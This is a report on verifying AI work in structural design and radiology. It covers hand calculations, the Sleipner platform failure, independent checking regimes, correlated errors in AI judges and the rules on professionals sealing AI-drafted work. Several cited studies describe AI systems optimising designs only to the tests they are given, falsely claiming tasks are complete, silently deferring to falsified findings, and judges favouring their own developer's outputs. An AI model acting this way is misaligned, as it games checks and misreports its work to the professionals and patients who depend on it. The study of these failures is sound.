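The engineer starts from the client's brief instead of the AI's calculation. Suppose the brief asks for an office floor on 6-metre beams spaced 4 metres apart. The floor weighs 2.5 kN per square metre (1 kN is roughly the weight of 100 kg), and the engineer allows another 2.5 for people and furniture, making 5 in total. Each beam carries a strip of floor 4 metres wide, so its load is 5 × 4 = 20 kN per metre of beam.

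The next step is to trace the load path, the route the weight takes to the ground. The floor rests on the beam, the beam on a column at each end, and the columns on their foundations. The beam carries 20 × 6 = 120 kN, so each column receives 60 kN from it. If the AI's model shows only 30 kN entering a column, it has omitted half of the load from the beam to that column.

The engineer then estimates the largest bending moment with the earlier formula for a beam resting on a support at each end, which engineers call simply supported:

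*wL*²/8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kN·m.

An AI output of 45 kN·m is therefore wrong, however convincing its drawings look.

A hand estimate leaves out small effects that a full model includes, so the engineer sets a tolerance, say 10%, before comparing the two. A result of 94 kN·m would pass, but 45 kN·m would need an explanation, which the size of the gap can suggest. The weight of the floor alone, 10 kN per metre, would give exactly 45 kN·m, so the model may have left out the load from people and furniture.

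The check can't reveal a mistake that the designer and the checker share. Suppose the brief was for an archive, where the shelves weigh 7.5 kN per square metre, but the AI designs an office floor and the checker copies the office load from the AI's drawings. Both calculate a moment of 90 kN·m, when the real load is 40 kN per metre and the real moment is 180 kN·m. A checker who had read the brief would have caught this. If the brief specified an office and the client later moved in the shelves, neither calculation would have revealed the problem.

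### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base. On August 23, 1991, its builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured in, and the base sank about 18 minutes later, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

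The base was a cluster of 24 cells. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. These filled with seawater, so the walls had to withstand its pressure. The designers calculated the forces with a finite element model, which divides a structure into small pieces and works out the forces in each. Their model had 23,000 pieces, but those around the tricells were too large. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil, the platform's operator, found the calculated shear forces there were only 53% of the correct values. Shear is the force that tends to slice through the wall near its ends.

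A short calculation gives the right shear. The water presses evenly on the wall, so each end carries half of the total. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, applies this to a simplified tricell with a 5-metre wall. The real wall failed under about 65 metres of water, which exerts a pressure of about 650 kN per square metre. In the simplified tricell, each end would then carry

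650 × 5 / 2 = 1,625 kN

for every metre of the wall's height. A model that found only 53% of this would report about 860 kN, far outside any reasonable tolerance. The original engineers apparently never did such a check, according to NAFEMS.

The engineers did check other places by hand, but Collins and colleagues explain that the software identified the critical locations for these checks, and the ends of the tricell walls were not among them. The model had underestimated the force there and the design software had overestimated the wall's strength, so nothing prompted the engineers to check that location.

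The platform might have failed even if the shear force had been calculated correctly. The design code's strength formula predicted that the wall would hold until the water reached 120 metres, and a safety factor of 1.5 required only 105 metres. A checker who calculated the correct force but used the same formula could therefore have passed the wall. Statoil also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own analysis. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised the investigation, blamed the modelling error combined with poorly anchored steel reinforcement. Collins and colleagues calculated that making certain steel bars half a metre longer would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water.

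The gas field was losing perhaps $1 million a day in income, so the designers worked out the replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, rather than wait for corrected software. Builders had finished most of the replacement by the time new computer results were ready.

### Who may check, and what the checker sees

Sleipner's contractor had formal quality assurance, but Statoil found that few people had evaluated the computer results independently. Some authorities therefore specify how independent a checker must be.

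The UK does this for bridges and other highway structures, which it divides into four categories. Warwickshire County Council's *Table of Structural Categories to CG 300* (2022) gives the spans for an ordinary structure. The last column shows how the checking work is usually divided.

| Category | Clear span | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 3 metres | Another engineer, who may be in the designer's team |
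| 1 | 3 to 8 metres | Another engineer, who may be in the designer's team |
| 2 | 8 to 20 metres | A separate team, which may be in the same firm |
| 3 | Longer or more complex structures | A separate firm |

In categories 2 and 3, the designer and the checker don't exchange calculations, so the checker can't copy a mistake from the designer's working. Essex Highways' *Technical Approval of Third Party Structures* also requires applicants to confirm the category with the approval authority before they apply, which stops designers from choosing an easier category on their own.

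The designer and checker still share some information. Highways England's *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2021) introduced a requirement for the designer to agree the design criteria with the checker before submitting them for approval. The checker can then question a doubtful load before anyone designs around it. But if both accept a wrong load, even a checker from a separate firm may confirm the wrong answer.

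Germany has state-recognised checking engineers for buildings, called *Prüfingenieure*. In Bavaria, they work on behalf of the building authority and under a ministry's supervision, according to the state regulation, Freistaat Bayern's *PrüfVBau*. Candidates need a record of above-average ability and a certificate from an examination board. Freistaat Bayern's *Als Prüfingenieure für Standsicherheit in Bayern sind anerkannt* (2024) lists each engineer's field and the date the recognition expires.

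The German check is also stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. For buildings that Bavaria classes as special, such as high-rises, someone other than the designer must check the structural calculations. If the authority doesn't do this itself, it alone chooses the checking engineer or office, according to Freistaat Bayern (2025), so a developer can't choose a lenient one. In Rhineland-Palatinate, checking engineers may also supervise construction to see that the builder follows the checked calculations, according to the Ministerium der Finanzen Rheinland-Pfalz.

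A German checking engineer receives the designer's calculations, unlike a UK checker in the higher categories. This makes it easier to find mistakes in them, but it also exposes the checker to anchoring, as when a radiologist sees the AI's answer first. Estimating the main forces before opening the designer's file would reduce that risk.

*Qualifications and internal checks versus independent proof of structural design* (2017) describes an intense European debate over whether firms' internal checks could replace third-party checks. Hennecke (2021), in *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau*, defends third-party checks, though as vice-president of the checking engineers' federation he has an interest in keeping them. The Sleipner accident supports his side, since Statoil concluded that internal controls at the contractor and a subcontractor should have found the errors, but one accident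 can't show how often internal checks succeed.

### How well AI does structural calculations

Language models can fail on a single beam if they do the arithmetic in text. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3 70B, now an old model, eight types of beam problem and ran each version 500 times. Its average accuracy on simply supported beams ranged from 73% to 94%, depending on the loads. For one beam that extended past its support, accuracy fell below 10% at some load positions. In one wrong answer, the model divided a load equally between two supports when the load stood directly over one of them, an error an engineer would notice at a glance.

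The same model exceeded 99% when it wrote code for a structural analysis program, which did the arithmetic. Its instructions included worked examples, so the gain didn't come only from the change of method.

Whole buildings are harder because an early mistake affects everything that follows. Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, divided the work among several AI agents, with automatic checks between the steps. The system modelled ten building frames correctly in 90% of attempts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded when asked to write the whole file at once. The file format was partly responsible, since the analysis program could open only 4% of GPT-5.4's files. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

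When the multi-agent system failed, it had usually left out a load, added an extra one, or given a part the wrong dimensions, such as giving a column a beam's cross-section. A simple check of the study's example building would reveal a missing load. The building has 564 square metres of floor slabs, each carrying 10 kN per square metre. Ignoring the frame's own weight, the supports must push up with a total of 5,640 kN. If the AI left out the load on one corner slab of 24.75 square metres, the total would be about 248 kN too low.

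That difference is only 4%, so it would have been within the 10% tolerance in the beam example. But adding up the loads involves no approximation, so the engineer can insist on an almost exact match. The sum would not reveal a column mistakenly given a beam's dimensions, because the supports would still carry 5,640 kN. The engineer would have to compare the columns' dimensions with the specification to find that mistake.

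*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finished-looking model can be misleading. The study tested nine AI configurations on 50 standard analysis tasks. With only general instructions, the AI produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in only 22.0%. Specialised instructions and validation steps raised the rate of correct completion to 82.9%. Even then, the AI succeeded in all three attempts at the same task only 67.3% of the time. In a separate set of tasks that started from images or CAD drawings, the overall success rate was 53.2%.

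### Using a physics program to accept or reject designs

An AI can also keep revising its design until a calculation shows that it is strong enough. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model proposed changes to a building's structure and a physics program calculated whether the result met the building code's limits on strength and movement.

The researchers then replaced the physics program with a language model that was given the design and the code limits but no calculated forces. It accepted 49.4% of the designs, but only 20.6% met the limits, so 58% of the designs it accepted were non-compliant. With a stronger language model, the figure was 57%. These results support the engineers' traditional rule that reading a design is no substitute for calculating the forces.

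Designs that passed the physics program's test often failed further checks. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91.3% of the designs met the limits the system was working towards, but only 35.6% also passed separate earthquake and wind simulations and a rule on the proportions of beams. The system often made columns thicker to meet the strength limits, which left the beams between them too short for their depth. When the researchers built the beam rule into the process, the share of designs that passed every check rose to 45.4%.

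An AI that revises a design until it passes a set of tests may produce a design that satisfies only those tests. An engineer should therefore withhold some tests from the AI, as Jiang and colleagues did with the earthquake and wind simulations. But those simulations used the same physical model as the main test, so a mistake in that model could go undetected in both.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a similar system that could change the sizes of parts but not the layout, so if a column was in the wrong place, the AI could only make the surrounding parts bigger. The study covered five simple types of flat structure and did not compare the system's designs with those of registered engineers in a blind test.

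### Loads, supports and robustness

Software can automate much of the hand check. It can apply the beam formula to every beam and add up the loads on every floor, while an engineer has time to check only a few of them. This would have helped with Sleipner, where engineers checked only some locations by hand. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) calls for analysis programs to warn users automatically about likely errors, but also for better teaching of how structures work.

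Choosing what to calculate is much harder to automate. In Geng's study, the researchers specified every load and support in the prompt and kept the type of loading the same for all ten buildings. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) also used consistent loads and supports across its 20 problems. Good results on these tests show that AI can model a structure somebody has already described, but a real designer also has to decide which loads apply, for example by determining whether a room is an office or an archive.

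AI can recognise some gaps in a description. Qin and colleagues included tasks with missing or contradictory information, and the AI asked for clarification in 95.8% of the cases that required it. The error in the archive is harder to detect because an office load is a normal value and nothing is missing from the calculation. Only someone who knows how the client will use the room can tell that the load is wrong.

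An engineer also has to look at the beam's connections and judge how they will behave. The 6-metre beam has a peak moment of 90 kN·m if its ends can rotate freely. If rigid connections stop them from rotating, the moment is *wL*²/12 = 60 kN·m at each end and 30 kN·m in the middle. An AI that assumes rigid ends could therefore choose a smaller beam without making an arithmetic error. But if the builder uses ordinary bolted connections that allow some rotation, the middle of the beam will have to resist more than 30 kN·m, and possibly as much as 90 kN·m.

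Robustness is a building's ability to survive local damage without a much larger collapse. Suppose a lorry knocks out a column where two of the 6-metre beams meet. If the beams are joined and now have to span 12 metres under the same load per metre, the peak moment is 20 × 12² / 8 = 360 kN·m, four times the original. Software can repeat this calculation for every column. An engineer still has to judge which accidents are plausible on that site, and how much of the building may fall if one happens.

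## Using software or a second AI as the checker

A hand calculation can expose a mistake in a structural program because it uses a different method. Where experts are scarce, software could do some of this checking, using either fixed rules or a second AI model that evaluates the first one's output. How well this works depends largely on whether the checker makes errors in the same cases as the model it checks.

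### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule is ordinary code that tests one condition. One rule could flag a draft report that puts a nodule in the right lung in the findings and the left lung in the conclusion. Others could flag a nodule with no measurement, or two normal kidneys when an earlier report records that one was removed. Such rules are as consistent and easy to inspect as Singapore's programs for checking building plans, but a rule can't find errors outside its condition. If the scan shows the nodule in the right lung and the draft puts it in the left throughout, the first rule passes the draft because its findings and conclusion agree.

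A model judge is a second AI that checks whether a draft is correct, often with access to the scan or the patient's records. It can find errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as the word "definite" where the evidence supports only "possible", but it also makes mistakes.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. A checker that misses 20% of errors leaves 100 undetected, or 1% of all outputs. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the model might miss 80% of the errors, leaving 400 undetected, or 4% of all outputs.

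Adding a checker helps only if it catches errors the others missed. One with a 20% miss rate would cut the remaining 100 errors to 20 if its misses were independent of the earlier ones, but all 100 would remain if it missed the same errors.

False alarms determine how much expert time the arrangement saves. If the checker also flags 5% of the 9,500 correct outputs, it raises 475 false alarms. An expert who reviews only flagged outputs would examine 875 with the independent checker, and nearly half would contain an error. With the checker that shares the model's blind spots, the expert would examine 575, and only about one in six would contain an error.

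### Where shared errors come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, two models that were both wrong agreed more often if they shared a developer or basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

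Shared training data is a likely cause, though the study didn't test this directly. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that models tend to favour their own writing. In their own study, when one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

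Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much a vote among several model judges is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.206, that is 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

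A checker built differently may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judging model and found that the two kinds' errors were also correlated. One possible reason is that some cases are hard for everyone, including the people who supply the correct answers.

The two models may also receive the same poor or difficult evidence. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (Tushar and Rubin, 2026), at least half of the synthetic CT slices with a nodule were missed by all four AI models, so no vote among them could have recovered those nodules. On real scans, a weighted vote scored 0.599 for detecting nodules, where 0.5 is chance, while the best single model scored 0.653. All seven systems tested by Sharma and colleagues missed a second fracture on one hip X-ray, so any of them would have approved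 another's incomplete answer.

### Rules and a model judge in simulated radiology work

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based checks with an AI judge on administrative work around scans. Six AI agents that could look up and change records each completed 91 text-based tasks about invented patients. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and four models with downloadable weights. They recorded whether anyone had told a doctor about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. In 43 of the tasks, an outside document contained a false statement, such as the wrong side for a pneumothorax in a transfer letter.

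Eleven rules covered checks such as whether a cited report existed and belonged to the right examination. The model judge, Gemma-4-31B, checked for overstated certainty, wrong timing and contradictions. Either the rules or the judge could block an entry before the agent saved it, and the agent could then revise it. The table gives the share of attempts with a high-severity error, one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

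| Safeguard | Attempts with a high-severity error | Entries blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | None | None |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Fixed rules and model judge | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the rules and the judge reduced high-severity errors by about a third, leaving two-thirds, which is closer to the 80% miss rate in the arithmetic than to the 20%. The drop from rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. About two-thirds of the blocks stopped a correct entry, but half of the false alarms from rules alone came from one rule, which rejected any status claim without a defined check. A hospital could probably reduce those false alarms by writing more rules.

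Rules worked well when the error was in the paperwork. In one task, a CT scan had unexpectedly shown a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctor. An agent tried to save an entry that mixed in a finding a doctor had already heard about, from the previous day's X-ray. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. But a rule can't check whether an outside doctor named the correct side. The most common high-severity errors were unsupported claims that something was certain or absent (30%) and unsupported claims that the task was complete (26%). With both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the attempts with a misleading document still ended in a high-severity error.

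Eminovic and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than the agent they used during development, so that the two would be less likely to miss the same errors. They also tried a larger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two of the agents, but it didn't reduce errors further. The choice of agent mattered more than either safeguard, since error rates with permissions alone ranged from 7.3% to 27.1% across agents.

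The study recommends two checks wherever an agent writes to the record. Software should flag statements that conflict with another source, and a person should confirm before the agent closes a task. The study used no images, so it doesn't show whether an AI judge could catch a misread scan.

### When a checker receives a false finding

An AI judge may change a correct answer if someone supplies a wrong one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone. The researchers then supplied a finding they had reversed, presented as either the output of an image analysis tool or a quotation from a radiologist, and the model answered again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

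| Model | False finding from a tool | False finding from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The stated source may not explain the whole difference. The model always received the radiologist's sentence, but it received the tool's finding only if it called the tool, which Sonnet 5 did in 8 of the 15 cases. The two findings also came in different formats, and the pilot was very small.

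The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the conflict. On one X-ray, Opus 5 first described both sides of the diaphragm as normally curved. After reading the false sentence, it reported that the curve was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Someone auditing only the second answer would see a confident description of the image and no sign that the description had changed. Telling the models to verify the tool's findings against the image reduced errors in three of the four models, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

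Answering before seeing the false finding didn't protect these models, much as reading first gave the radiologists in Pesapane's study little protection. A hospital can still use the judge's first answer. Software could save it before the judge sees the draft, and a fixed rule could send the case to a radiologist whenever the saved answer and the draft disagree.

### When a checker ignores the image

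A model that receives a scan may not use it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight AI systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, either one that reversed the correct answer or one that left it unchanged. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes whatever it was shown. Mistral-Small-4 changed its answers about as often after either kind of swap. Four systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers after a swap made those answers wrong.

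Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a system's failure to use the image. One language model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than either LLaVA-Med or Mistral. On a set in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. Confidence didn't reveal the problem either, since the systems that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of it than when it didn't.

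For some of the questions, a model had to judge whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray, as a checker would. On a score that gave correct and incorrect sentences equal weight, two of the models that used the image, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, did not do significantly better than the text-only model. A checker built on either of these two models might approve any sentence that sounds plausible.

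All eight systems run on openly available models, so leading commercial models may do better. A hospital can test one by pairing draft reports with X-rays from patients with the opposite findings and counting how many reports the checker still approves.

Checkers that read only text can have a similar fault. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare an AI statement with the radiologist's report and a cited reference article. The usual test replaces or removes the article, so a checker can pass without reading the report. Models trained without examples of contradicted statements passed this test but accepted 83.0% of the AI statements that contradicted the report. Models trained with such examples accepted 23.9%, at a setting that rejected 10% of the correct statements.

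That 23.9% is close to the 20% miss rate in the arithmetic. But these checkers need a radiologist's report for comparison, and a hospital doesn't have that report if it wants to check a draft before a radiologist reads the scan.

### RadMatch: scoring a report finding by finding

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) also compares a draft with a radiologist's report and records every difference. A language model first splits each report into single findings, such as "small left pleural effusion", and pairs those that concern the same abnormality. Rules then compare details such as the side and whether the finding is normal, while the language model grades less structured details such as the diagnosis. If the radiologist reported fluid in the lungs and the draft describes them as free of fluid, RadMatch pairs the two statements and records a serious error.

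The researchers compared RadMatch's error counts with radiologists' counts, using a scale on which 1 means both rank the reports identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. On ReXVal, a set of 200 chest X-ray reports, RadMatch scored 0.79, while radiologists scored 0.81 against each other. On body CT, it scored 0.45 for clinically significant errors, compared with 0.40 between radiologists. For all errors on CT, it scored 0.53, compared with 0.69 between radiologists. The developers of RadRef found that report length alone scores 0.55 on ReXVal, so length may account for part of RadMatch's 0.79.

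Three radiologists also reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations. They confirmed 98.5% of its pairings and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They disagreed more often with its ratings of importance, downgrading 25 of the 100 errors it had labeled significant. The same language model agreed with radiologists about as well when prompted for just a single error count, so RadMatch's main advantage is that a person can inspect each decision.

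In 38 of 41 tests of CT report-writing models, RadMatch also found more significant errors in the models' fluent drafts than in a fixed template that described every patient as normal. RadMatch treats the radiologist's report as correct, so it would penalise a draft for a real finding that the radiologist had missed.

### RadRef: scoring without a radiologist's report

RadRef needs only the X-ray, the draft and the reason for the examination. As Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, explain, one AI model estimates the probability *I* that each of 69 possible findings is present on the X-ray. Another works out whether the draft asserts the finding, denies it or leaves it out. Before weighting, the score for each finding is

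- *I* − 0.75 if the draft asserts it
- 0.25 − *I* if the draft denies it
- 0 if the draft doesn't mention it.

Suppose the model puts the probability of a pleural effusion at 0.80. A draft that lists the effusion as present scores 0.05, one that lists it as absent scores −0.55, and one that omits it scores 0. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to why the patient had the X-ray, then divides the total by the best possible score for that image.

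On ReXVal, RadRef ranked 73.1% of pairs of reports on the same X-ray in the same order as radiologists did, excluding pairs it scored equally. That was close to the results of two established methods that need a radiologist's report. Counting ties as half right lowers agreement to 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement fell when the researchers substituted another patient's X-ray, so RadRef uses the image.

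RadRef did less well on drafts that AI models had written. When ranking 100 such drafts by the number of omitted findings, it agreed with one radiologist 64.1% of the time and with another 53.0%. For false findings, its main score agreed with them 50.1% and 51.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A separate score designed for false findings did somewhat better, at 53.4% and 61.7%. RadRef doesn't assess a finding's side, severity or change over time, so a draft could put an effusion in the wrong lung without losing points. And if the image model misses the effusion, a draft that wrongly rules it out will get a better score.

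### Measuring the checker against something outside it

Software with fixed rules can check for mismatched sides, missing measurements, outdated reports and other conditions that can be written down. An expert doesn't need to repeat those checks if the hospital has tested the code. A second AI can add warnings and help an expert decide which drafts to read first, but the evidence so far doesn't support letting its approval replace the expert's. Jiang and colleagues found that in building design, a calculation is a better check than a language model.

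Before relying on a judge, a hospital needs to know what share of the first model's errors the judge misses. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this. In the earlier example, a judge that misses 400 of the 500 errors and wrongly flags 600 of the 9,500 correct outputs is still right 90% of the time.

The reference standard for this test has to be independent of both models. If a third AI supplied it, any mistake that AI shared with the other two would count as a correct answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for doctors who work with AI, counting how often the doctor and the AI are wrong about the same case. The paper notes that current reporting standards don't appear to require this count. The proposal hasn't yet been tried in practice.

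Such an audit takes a lot of expert time when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, experts must examine about 2,000 to find 100 errors. A judge that missed 20 of those 100 could have a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 12% to 28%. Updating either model can change which errors the two share, so the hospital would have to repeat the audit after each update.

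## Who signs, and what the signature requires

An architect or engineer seals a set of drawings, and a radiologist signs a report, because software can flag a mistake but can't lose a licence or pay compensation for one. Three questions about the signature are easy to confuse: whether the law requires a person to check the work, who is liable if the work is wrong, and whether the check finds errors.

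Suppose AI draws a community hall with only one exit, an architect seals the plan, and the building department approves it. The seal meets a legal requirement, and the architect may face discipline or a lawsuit if people can't get out in a fire, but neither the seal nor the liability shows whether the architect checked the number of exits.

### Responsible control

In the United States, an architect may seal drawings only after exercising responsible control over them. Engineers call the equivalent duty responsible charge. NCARB, the council of US architecture licensing boards, defines responsible control as ultimate authority over the design and technical decisions, along with the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate and integrate them. The definition doesn't require the architect to draw anything, and architects have long sealed drawings made by junior staff.

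AI fits less easily into the rules on whose work an architect may seal. A version of NCARB's *Rules of Conduct* allows architects to seal their own work and work prepared by "persons" under their responsible control. They may also seal the work of another architect registered in the same jurisdiction if they have reviewed it. AI is neither a person nor a registered architect. An architect who seals AI-generated drawings would probably have to argue that the AI was a tool, like drafting software, and that the drawings are the architect's own work.

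### What the professional bodies have decided

NCARB's board of directors adopted a position on AI in 2024, after a workshop with 150 members of licensing boards. Building Enclosure reprints it as *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. The workshop participants disagreed about how regulators should deal with AI, but they largely agreed that boards shouldn't restrict useful technology, that NCARB shouldn't assess particular products, and that any rule on AI must keep the architect in responsible control and accountable for everything under the seal.

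NCARB also planned to reassess whether the current definition of responsible control suits work done with AI. It had put an amendment on responsible control to its members a year earlier (*Resolutions to be Acted Upon*, 2023), and it has since surveyed practitioners on whether the definition adequately allows them to use AI.

No revision had followed by early 2026. The California Architects Board's *Board Meeting* (2026) includes the three resolutions that NCARB drafted in January 2026 for its annual meeting in June. They concern an agreement with the UK's registration board, a cleanup of older policies, and certification for architects who took discontinued exams. None of the summaries mentions AI or responsible control. California's board was still gathering information, and in November 2025 it heard from a retired chief counsel of the state's motor vehicle department about regulating new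 technology.

In January 2026, the American Institute of Architects (AIA), the main professional body for US architects, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Architectural Profession*, a position statement that encourages architects to explore AI under "responsible oversight" but doesn't cover sealing. AIA's *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms*, last updated in October 2025, is more specific. It holds architects accountable for all work produced with AI and requires qualified professionals to review and validate every output. It doesn't explain what that review should involve, so an architect who glances at each sheet and one who recalculates the exit widths could both claim to have followed it.

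Engineering bodies have been more specific. In 2025, NCEES, the national council of US engineering and surveying boards, adopted a position that licensed professionals must independently check AI outputs before using them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, passes this position on to the state's engineers, but Idaho has not made the position a law or rule.

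North Carolina's rules already prohibit engineers from sealing work unless they were in responsible charge of it. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors explains how this applies to AI. The engineer must control all the data that goes into the software, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

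For the 6-metre office beam, an engineer can meet the last condition with a short calculation that gives 90 kN·m. For a whole frame, the engineer could use ordinary analysis software. The condition is harder to apply to a floor plan, because two architects given the same brief would not draw the same plan. It makes sense there only if it means the professional could have produced an acceptable design without AI.

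North Carolina's condition is that the engineer be able to reproduce the result. An engineer who could have calculated the 90 kN·m but didn't would meet that condition and still miss an AI output of 45 kN·m. The NCEES position is stricter on this point because it requires the engineer to check the output.

### An engineer who sealed AI-drafted work

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on how engineers should behave. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the board considered the case of "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor had recently retired. Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a groundwater pollutant and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

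Engineer A checked the report's key facts against professional journals but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that some dimensions didn't line up and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The ethics board accepted the way Engineer A had checked the report but objected to other things, including that the engineer had uploaded the client's data to an open AI tool without permission. It found that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. The board's view was that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

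The opinion can't settle what the law requires, because NSPE is a professional society, not a licensing board or court. The case is also easy to judge, because the client noticed the errors on reading the plans, so almost any careful review would have found them. It would be harder to judge an engineer who spent two days checking AI-generated plans and missed one undersized pipe.

The opinion is less clear on whether engineers must tell clients that they used AI. Its discussion treats AI's large contribution as something the engineer should have disclosed, but it concludes that engineers are obliged to disclose AI use only if the contract requires it. The AIA asks architects in its guidance to disclose when and how they use AI. Disclosure would help a plan reviewer, who could then look for mistakes AI tends to make, such as notes that point to the wrong part of a drawing.

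### When the professional drew nothing

NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion". Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design doesn't count. So an engineer who bought a complete set of AI-generated plans, checked every line and found every error would still lack responsible charge.

This requirement is practical because someone who sees only the finished drawings can't tell which assumptions went into them. In the earlier example of an archive that AI designed as an office, an engineer would have had to read the brief or talk to the client to learn about the shelves.

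Architects can be involved in a design without drawing it, by making the main decisions. For the hall, an architect could tell the AI before it starts that the charity will hold concerts, that the roof must have safe access and that the kitchen must open onto the main room. The architect could then compare several layouts, reject those with exits too close together, and calculate the exit widths of the chosen one. NSPE's board similarly compares AI to an engineering intern whose supervisor sets the constraints, questions the recommendations and makes sure to understand the result.

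The comparison with an intern has limits, because a supervisor can look at an intern's work each afternoon and ask why a column has moved, while an AI tool may produce the whole set of drawings in minutes. North Carolina expects the engineer to review work in progress as well as the final product. To comply, a firm might have to divide the AI's work into stages and have the engineer approve the layout before the software sizes the beams. This would also make errors easier to correct, since a wrong column position affects everything that follows.

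None of these positions cites a disciplinary case or court ruling on sealed AI-generated drawings. Until a board or court decides such a case, an architect can't be sure how much involvement is enough.

### British Columbia's rules for engineers

Canada's regulators give the responsible professional more specific duties. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) explains how engineers in British Columbia can meet their existing obligations when they use AI, and Ontario's regulator has adopted it as a guideline.

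British Columbia's bylaws require a documented risk assessment for all professional work. An engineer who uses AI may also have to record the tool's version, run the tool on test cases and keep the inputs and outputs. If the software changes as it learns, the engineer may need to validate its output at every use. The firm must keep project records for at least ten years after the project ends, which matters because faults such as leaks can take years to appear.

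If the assessment classes the work as high-risk, an independent professional must review it. Relying only on the person who seals the drawings is a weakness because that person may have chosen the AI tool, written its instructions and become attached to its design. UK highway authorities and German building authorities require similar independent checks for structures.

The advisory recommends that engineers not rely on AI for work with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the reasoning behind the output. This may be too strict to follow, because nobody can trace how a large language model arrived at a particular beam size. But engineers already require independent calculations to check the results of their analysis programs, and if the beam passes the same kind of check, it matters much less how the AI chose it.

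### Who may interpret a scan

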